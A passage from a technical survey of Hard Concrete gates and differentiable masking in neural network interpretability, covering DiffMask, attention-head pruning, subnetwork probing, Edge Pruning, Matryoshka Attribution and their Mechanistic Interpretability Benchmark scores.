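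Someone who wants to keep the sampled masks can draw many and average the results. For the two-word review, the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.42, so averaging 100 draws gives a standard error of about 0.04. It's better to average the divergences than the outputs, because when outputs are averaged, masks that preserve the prediction partly offset those that reverse it. The average output of 0.75 has a divergence of only 0.29 from the original prediction. The share of draws in which the label changes, here 25%, is also useful and easy to understand.

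It would help if papers always named the kind of mask they evaluated. De Cao and colleagues report that BERT's F1 score hardly changed under masking, and that in question answering the prediction usually stayed the same even when masks from the higher layers removed more than 95% of the tokens. They don't specify whether the model received sampled, averaged or thresholded gates in these tests. If the gates were averaged, the model could still have received some information from the "removed" tokens.

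### What a score of 0.5 means

In DiffMask and GraphMask, a score of 0.5 means the gate would be exactly 0 in half of all draws and at least slightly open in the other half. It doesn't mean that the token is half as important as one with a score of 1, that removing it would halve the model's confidence, or that there is a 50% chance the model used it.

With a multiplier of 20, training keeps any word whose removal causes a divergence above 0.05. Words whose removal causes divergences of 0.3 and 3 should therefore both score near 1, so the scores don't measure effect size.

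Two scores of 0.5 also don't mean that either word is enough on its own. If either "brilliant" or "moving" is enough, the lowest loss comes from always keeping one and always dropping the other. With two scores of 0.5, both words would be missing in up to a quarter of draws, because the gates have independent noise.

A score near 0.5 more likely means that training hasn't settled. The multiplier may still be oscillating, or the gate may have stopped at a fractional value that suits the relaxed objective but not the original one.

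The same score can also come from different calculations. With the "film" gate's settings, a keep probability of 0.5 corresponds to an expected gate value of 0.25, and an expected gate value of 0.5 to a keep probability of 0.77. In DiffMask, 0.5 could be the product of 25 votes of about 0.97 each. In PyTorch Geometric, it could mean that a two-layer network needs the edge in only one layer.

One can test whether the model needs a token with a score of 0.5 by thresholding all the other gates and running the model twice, once with the token fully present and once with it fully removed.

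## 2019 to 2026: masks over a model's own components

DiffMask and GraphMask find the inputs, hidden states or messages that matter for one example at a time. Other researchers have attached Hard Concrete gates to the model's own components, such as attention heads, neurons, weights and the connections between them, to find which ones a whole task depends on. These masks usually need no gating network, because training directly adjusts a separate location $a$ for each component. The finished mask applies to every example of the task.

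A task-level mask doesn't depend on the input, so it can't encode the model's prediction by keeping one set of components for positive reviews and another for negative ones. It therefore avoids the encoding problem that can affect gating networks, but it reflects only average effects. Suppose closing an attention head causes a divergence of 2, but only in 5% of examples, for an average of 0.1. If the multiplier $\lambda$ is 5, training keeps a component only if closing it causes an average divergence above 0.2, so it will close this head even though a few predictions depend on it.

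### Attention heads

In a transformer, attention heads move information between tokens, and each layer has several of them working in parallel. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, measured how many heads a translation model needs. They multiplied each head's output by a Hard Concrete gate, so a closed head contributes zero, and minimised

$$\text{translation loss} + \lambda \sum_i P(z_i \neq 0).$$

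The encoder, which reads the source sentence, had 48 heads, eight in each of six layers. On English–Russian text from WMT, a standard collection for translation research, the model with 10 of these heads left stayed within 0.15 points of the full model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations. On film subtitles, it lost only 0.25 points with four heads left.

Before pruning the model, Voita and colleagues identified what some of its heads do. Some attend to the neighbouring word, some follow grammatical relations such as that between a verb and its subject, and one in the first layer attends to the rarest words in the sentence. The model still had heads in all these roles when 17 heads were left, but with further pruning some roles moved to other heads, and heads that attended to neighbouring words began to follow grammatical relations too.

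The roles could move because the encoder's weights kept training along with the gates. (Voita and colleagues froze the decoder, which writes the translation, to keep roles from moving there.) The masks therefore show how few heads are enough once the model has adapted, but not exactly which heads the original model relied on. Pruning still worked better than starting with a small model. When the researchers gated all 144 heads in the encoder and decoder, a model pruned to 28 heads scored 32.27 on subtitles, against 32.4 for the full model and 31.84 for a model trained from scratch with the same 28 heads.

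### Weights and neurons

In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) kept the model's weights fixed. They wanted to address a problem with probing, which is that a powerful enough classifier reading the hidden states can learn the task by itself, so its success reveals little about the model.

Their alternative, subnetwork probing, looks for a part of the model that already does the task. Each gate multiplies a single weight, all the weights of a neuron, or a whole weight matrix, and a closed gate sets those weights to zero. A simple output layer, trained along with the gates, turns BERT's final states into labels. The table compares neuron masks with a one-hidden-layer classifier, on both the trained BERT and a copy with random weights. The scores are accuracy for word classes and the standard measures for the other two tasks.

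| | Word classes | Grammatical structure | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained BERT, masks | 93.39 | 86.86 | 87.94 |
| Trained BERT, classifier | 90.25 | 76.65 | 84.80 |
| Random BERT, masks | 71.53 | 39.84 | 30.83 |
| Random BERT, classifier | 69.16 | 42.81 | 53.25 |

A good probe should score high on the trained model and low on the random one. The masks scored higher than the classifier on the trained model in all three tasks. Cao and colleagues also say that masks are worse at learning a task on their own, but the results on the random model clearly support this only for recognizing names. When labeling word classes, the masks learned slightly more from random weights than the classifier did. Choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training, so good performance from a masked network doesn't prove that the full network uses the same parts for the task.

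In the trained BERT, the subnetwork of remaining weights for word classes was in lower layers than the one for grammatical structure, which was in lower layers than the one for names. Earlier research had found the same order by training classifiers on each layer. When BERT's layers had random weights, the subnetworks were spread evenly across them.

### Neurons that change a prediction

De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, turned DiffMask's search around and tried to change the prediction by replacing as few neurons as possible. Their gate $m$ therefore works the other way round, with 1 meaning that the neuron's value $h$ gives way to a learned value $b$:

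$$\hat{h} = (1 - m)\,h + m\,b .$$

The model was a recurrent language model with 1,300 hidden units. In one task, the replacement had to switch the model's preferred verb from singular to plural, or the reverse. In another, it had to switch "he" to "she", or the reverse, in sentences that mention a person's profession. Training minimised the ratio of the original word's probability to the new word's, with a limit on the number of non-zero gates. Replacing an average of 5 units at the subject of the sentence switched the verb in 88.8% of cases, and replacing 5.7 units switched the pronoun in 95.8%.

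This experiment also provides a second comparison between the Hard Concrete and REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline.

| Method | Limit on units | Success | Units replaced | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Looser | 100.0% | 20.0 | 5.2 hours |
| REINFORCE | Tighter | 87.6% | 6.0 | 3.6 hours |
| Hard Concrete | Tighter | 92.3% | 4.3 | 0.5 hours |

With the same limit, the Hard Concrete was about seven times faster, succeeded more often and replaced fewer units. REINFORCE was less accurate only at the tighter limit, although De Cao and colleagues say it always was. As in the DiffMask test, they didn't try a stronger version of REINFORCE.

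The learned values make the result harder to interpret. Many are close to 1 or $-1$, the most extreme values that a unit in this kind of network can take. For example, one unit is set to 1 to produce "he" and to $-1$ to produce "she". Forcing a unit to an extreme value can change a prediction even if the unit normally plays a small part in it. A version of the method that replaced units at every word did find two units that earlier research had linked to grammatical number, one in all 25 runs and the other in 44% of them.

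De Cao and colleagues also trained five copies of the language model from different random starting weights. The number of units and the success rate hardly varied across the five, so the finding that a few units are enough doesn't depend on one particular set of starting weights.

After training, they rounded each gate to 1 if its expected value exceeded 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. To make the sampled gates resemble the rounded ones, they limited the expected number of gates strictly between 0 and 1 during training. This is sensible, but their appendix also says that the gates, like those in DiffMask, can never be exactly 1. If so, every non-zero gate would be fractional, and the new limit would only be a second limit on $L_0$. Setting the upper stretch limit $r$ above 1 would avoid this problem.

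### Connections between components

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, which searches for circuits by testing connections one at a time and removing those with little effect. The paper compared ACDC with a version of subnetwork probing adapted to find circuits. This version has no extra output layer, can measure the divergence from the full model's output, and can replace a masked component's output with its output on a different prompt instead of zero. ACDC did better, but the masks in that comparison could only remove whole components, not individual connections.

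Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, gated the connections instead. Each component in a transformer adds its output to a running sum that all later components read, so there is an edge from every component to every later one. Edge Pruning gives each edge a Hard Concrete gate. If $y_j$ is the output of component $j$ on the real prompt and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on an altered prompt, component $i$ computes

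$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j < i} \big[\, z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \,\big]\Big).$$

In one task, the model completes sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The altered prompt is the same sentence with different names, so a closed edge still carries everything the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. This keeps the model's internal states close to normal, with no need to learn a replacement vector. But it also means that when a circuit has 1% of the edges, the model still uses the other 99%, which carry information other than which names are in the prompt.

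Each component now reads a different sum, so the program has to store all the earlier outputs separately, which takes more memory. The next table compares the method with ACDC and with edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every edge from gradients. All three methods removed 96.6% of the edges in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters. A lower divergence is better because it means the circuit's output is closer to the full model's.

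| Method | Divergence, 200 examples | Time | Divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Edge Pruning was far more faithful than the other two methods on this task, though the gradient method is much faster with few examples. On two simpler tasks, the three methods were much closer in faithfulness. Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuit in each of two small transformers compiled from known algorithms, when closed edges were replaced with zeros.

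Bhaskar and colleagues then applied it to CodeLlama-13B, a model more than 100 times larger, on questions about the value of expressions such as "(not False) and True". A circuit with 1,041 of the model's 3.87 million edges answered 79.25% correctly when the prompt gave instructions, compared with 82% for the full model. A circuit with 1,464 edges answered 87.25% correctly when the prompt gave three worked examples, compared with 89.25% for the full model. The circuits shared 653 edges, which suggests that the model processes both kinds of prompt in much the same way.

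Accuracy makes these circuits look slightly better than they are. On a separate measure of exact matches, the circuits scored 90% and 91.25%, while the full model scores 100%. If this is the share of questions on which a circuit gives the full model's answer, the first circuit changes about 10% of the answers, though its accuracy is only 2.75 points lower than the full model's. Bhaskar and colleagues also warn that a circuit can match every output and still misrepresent how the full model computes them.

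### Getting a mask of the right size

Controlling how many gates close has proved difficult for all these methods. Cao and colleagues raised the penalty gradually to a preset value, leaving it at zero for the first quarter of training and increasing it over the next half. Its effect still depended heavily on the task. Raising the final penalty from 1 to 25 lowered the score on word classes by 2.7 points and the score on names by 15.7. One penalty value can't be right for every task, and comparing the sizes of masks trained with the same penalty could be misleading.

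Large networks can be harder still. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) reported that a large image classifier trained with these gates either kept all its weights and its full accuracy, or lost weights and did about as badly as random guessing. Gallego-Posada and colleagues (2022) object that fixed penalties take many runs to tune and, unlike a constraint with a multiplier, give no direct control over how many gates close. But in their experiments, fixed penalties could also prune this kind of network with suitable training settings for the gates, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the 2019 failure.

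Edge Pruning also uses multipliers, but the target needs some care. If $s$ is the current share of removed edges and $t$ is the target, the loss includes

$$\lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2 ,$$

where gradient steps raise $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ as long as $s$ falls short of $t$. The target rises from 0 during training. Because runs usually end slightly below it, Bhaskar and colleagues recommend setting the final target above 1, although no mask can remove more than all the edges. The multipliers then never stop growing, so the supposed constraint works more like a penalty that keeps rising until training ends.

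Even so, edge gates alone had trouble removing large shares of the edges. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore added a gate for each component and multiplied it by the gates on the edges leaving that component, so one component gate can close hundreds of edges at once.

The printed sampling formula may be part of the difficulty. It multiplies the noise by 2/3 but leaves the location unchanged, which is equivalent to using a temperature of 1.5 instead of the usual 2/3. At $a = 0$, about 95% of draws would be strictly between 0 and 1, compared with 66% at the usual temperature. It could be a misprint, but Arora and colleagues print the same scaling and say they followed the code as well as the paper. The formula is worth checking before using the method, because Edge Pruning rounds its gates after training and rounding does more damage when many gates are fractional.

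### Matryoshka Attribution

A mask of one size also doesn't show which of its components matter most. To see how well a model works with 1%, 5% or 20% of its components, we would have to train three masks. In September 2026, Arora and colleagues proposed a method that learns a single ranking for all sizes, which they named after the Russian dolls that fit inside one another. Each component has a score $s_i$, which starts at 0, and each training step works like this:

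1. Draw a budget $k$ at random between 1 and $N - 1$, where $N$ is the number of components.
2. Draw a prompt and an altered version of it with a different correct answer.
3. Find the number $c_k$ for which the gates $z_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}(s_i + c_k)$ add up to exactly $k$.
4. Run the frozen model on the original prompt, mixing each component's output with its output on the altered prompt in the proportions $z_i$ and $1 - z_i$.
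5. Compute the loss and update the scores by gradient descent.

The next table shows the gates for four components with made-up scores.

| Component | Score | Gate, $k = 1$ | Gate, $k = 2$ | Gate, $k = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| C | −1 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| D | −3 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Here $c_k$ is about $-2.1$ for a budget of 1, 0 for a budget of 2 and 2.1 for a budget of 3. A larger budget opens every gate further but never changes their order, so the top component at one budget is also in the mask for every larger budget. The method needs no $L_0$ penalty because the gates always add up to the budget, so for a given budget one gate can open further only if others close by the same total amount.

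The gradient shows how they compete. Let $g_i$ be the slope of the loss with respect to gate $i$. Then

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial s_i} = z_i (1 - z_i)\,(g_i - \bar{g}),$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the average slope over all components, weighted by $z_i(1 - z_i)$. A component's score rises if opening its gate lowers the loss by more than this average. Starting from equal scores, the first step of plain gradient descent gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients that puts more weight on the middle of the path. Training then refines that ranking by taking account of which other components are present.

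The method also needs no random noise in the gates. With the Hard Concrete, noise gives a closed gate a chance to reopen, and here the random budget does much the same. At a budget of 1, the factor $z(1 - z)$ for component D is only 0.006, so its score barely changes. At a budget of 3, the factor is 0.21, and the score can rise if the component is useful.

All the gates are fractional in training, so components with low scores can still leak information. This matters less than it would for DiffMask because only the order of the scores counts, and tests of the method use hard masks that keep the top $k$ components and fully replace the rest. Arora and colleagues also tried hard masks in training, using the sigmoid's gradient in the backward pass. On a validation set, this lowered the average score for whole components from 2.06 to 1.96 but raised it for edges from 6.59 to 6.88. Training on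 soft masks and testing on hard ones therefore seems to do little harm here.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

These scores come from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025. Its circuit track covers 12 task-model combinations, using four language models ranging from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks include name completion, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

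For each mask size, the benchmark measures how much higher the circuit scores the right answer than the altered prompt's answer. It rescales this difference so that replacing every component gives 0 and the full model gives 1. The main score, CPR, is the area under the curve of this value plotted against the share of components kept, from 0.1% to 100%. A random ranking scores about 0.25.

On the official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, Matryoshka Attribution scored 5.6 for edges and the runner-up scored 1.95. It led on every combination of task and model, by 46% to 343%.

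But a circuit that behaved exactly like the full model at every size would score only about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits' preference for the right answer, averaged over sizes, is more than five times as strong as the full model's. The method achieves this partly by removing components that lower this preference. It is clearly very good at finding components that raise or lower the preference, but the resulting circuits are poor copies of the model. A mask that changed the output this much would violate DiffMask's constraint.

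Because the preference has no upper bound and CPR gives most of its weight to large circuits, Arora and colleagues added a second measure, compactness. It is the share of examples on which the circuit prefers the right answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. The table gives validation averages over the 12 combinations. The Hard Concrete rows are Edge Pruning and Node Pruning, a version that Arora and colleagues made to gate whole components.

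| Masks over | Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |
| Components | Hard Concrete | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| Components | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Edges | Matryoshka Attribution | 6.59 | 0.83 |
| Edges | Hard Concrete | 2.53 | 0.56 |
| Edges | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.61 | 0.94 |

Matryoshka Attribution has by far the highest CPR, but integrated gradients is about as good on components, and better on edges, at finding small circuits that still get the answer right. Drawing small budgets more often raised Matryoshka's compactness on edges above 0.9 but slightly lowered its CPR. The Hard Concrete comes second for edges on CPR and last on compactness, partly because each Hard Concrete run targets one circuit size, while both measures cover many.

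### How fair is the comparison?

Arora and colleagues tuned the older methods themselves, trying different learning rates and sparsity targets on the validation set. They gave Node Pruning 3,000 training steps, compared with 500 for their own method. With the sparsity target that gave the best CPR, Node Pruning trailed Matryoshka Attribution by 0.44 on the public test set and did worse on all 12 combinations. But they searched for the best sparsity target at only one learning rate, because trying every pair would have taken too much computation.

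They also ran a comparison that used each method as intended, with a separate Node Pruning mask for each size. This cut the gap to 0.21, and Node Pruning scored better on 2 of the 12 combinations. But Node Pruning needed nine masks for most tasks, each trained for 3,000 steps, or about 50 times the computation of one Matryoshka run. Ten times as much training would have raised Matryoshka's own score by another 0.24, so its practical advantage is larger than the difference in scores.

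The separate Node Pruning masks were already almost nested. On average, 90% of the components in a smaller mask were also in a larger one. This supports the idea of a single ranking, since no ranking would work well if the components the model needed were quite different at different mask sizes. The overlap was lower, at about 80%, for the two largest models on multiple-choice questions.

Another baseline, differentiable binary masking (DBM), tests whether the Hard Concrete's noise and exact zeros help. It uses an ordinary sigmoid gate without noise, lowers the gate's temperature during training, and penalises the average gate value. On whole components, DBM did slightly worse than Node Pruning, trailing Matryoshka by 0.59 compared with Node Pruning's 0.44. On individual neurons, its average CPR over eight grammar and arithmetic tasks was 4.8, against 2.8 for the Hard Concrete and 6.2 for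 Matryoshka. The noise and exact zeros therefore gave no consistent advantage. Matryoshka's lead on neurons may be overstated, because Arora and colleagues adjusted an optimiser setting for it on one of those eight tasks.

Two variants of Matryoshka Attribution support the same conclusion. Adding random noise to the version with hard masks lowered its validation score on all 12 combinations. Using the Hard Concrete's gradient in the backward pass reduced the average score from 2.06 to 0.58, not far above a random ranking. That variant seems to use only the gradient from the Hard Concrete method, so Node Pruning is the fairer test.

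The results also vary by chance on some tasks. On the hardest science questions, three runs of Matryoshka Attribution averaged 2.50 with a standard deviation of 0.43, while the run reported in the main results scored 2.99. The average over all 12 combinations had a standard deviation of only about 0.04.

Arora and colleagues also include uniform gradient sampling as an alternative, which Li and Janson compared with Hard Concrete sampling in 2024. Scores are available for three of the 12 combinations.

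| | Edge Pruning, CPR | Uniform sampling, CPR | Edge Pruning, compactness | Uniform sampling, compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 Small | 3.17 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Names, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.21 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 3.44 | 1.08 | 0.61 | 0.95 |

Edge Pruning scores clearly higher on CPR but does clearly worse on compactness. The scores near 1 for uniform gradient sampling could come from circuits that stay close to the full model's behaviour at most sizes. Those circuits would then be better explanations than Edge Pruning's, despite their lower scores. An average of 1 can also come from a mix of values above and below it, so the full curves would be needed to confirm this. The methods differed in training as well as in their gates, since Edge Pruning ran for 5,000 steps and uniform gradient sampling used between about 7,000 and 114,000 examples.

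### Where Hard Concrete gates remain in use

*NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori and Pavlick, 2023), a toolkit for finding subnetworks, provides Hard Concrete masks for weights and neurons, along with a method that gradually hardens a soft mask. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses subnetwork probing, with the same stretch limits as Cao and colleagues, and rounds the gates after training.

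*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) looks for attention heads that aren't needed for a task, much as Voita and colleagues did, but it freezes the model and replaces the Hard Concrete with the straight-through estimator. The backward pass uses the slope of a sigmoid, and all the gates start open, at a sigmoid value of about 0.99. The method adds no noise, but a gate that closes by mistake can still reopen because the sigmoid's slope is never exactly zero.

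None of these task-level methods replaces DiffMask for explaining single predictions. Matryoshka Attribution learns one list of scores for a whole dataset, and Arora and colleagues leave training a network to score each example for future work. Such a network would have to read the model's states, so it might again encode the prediction in the mask.
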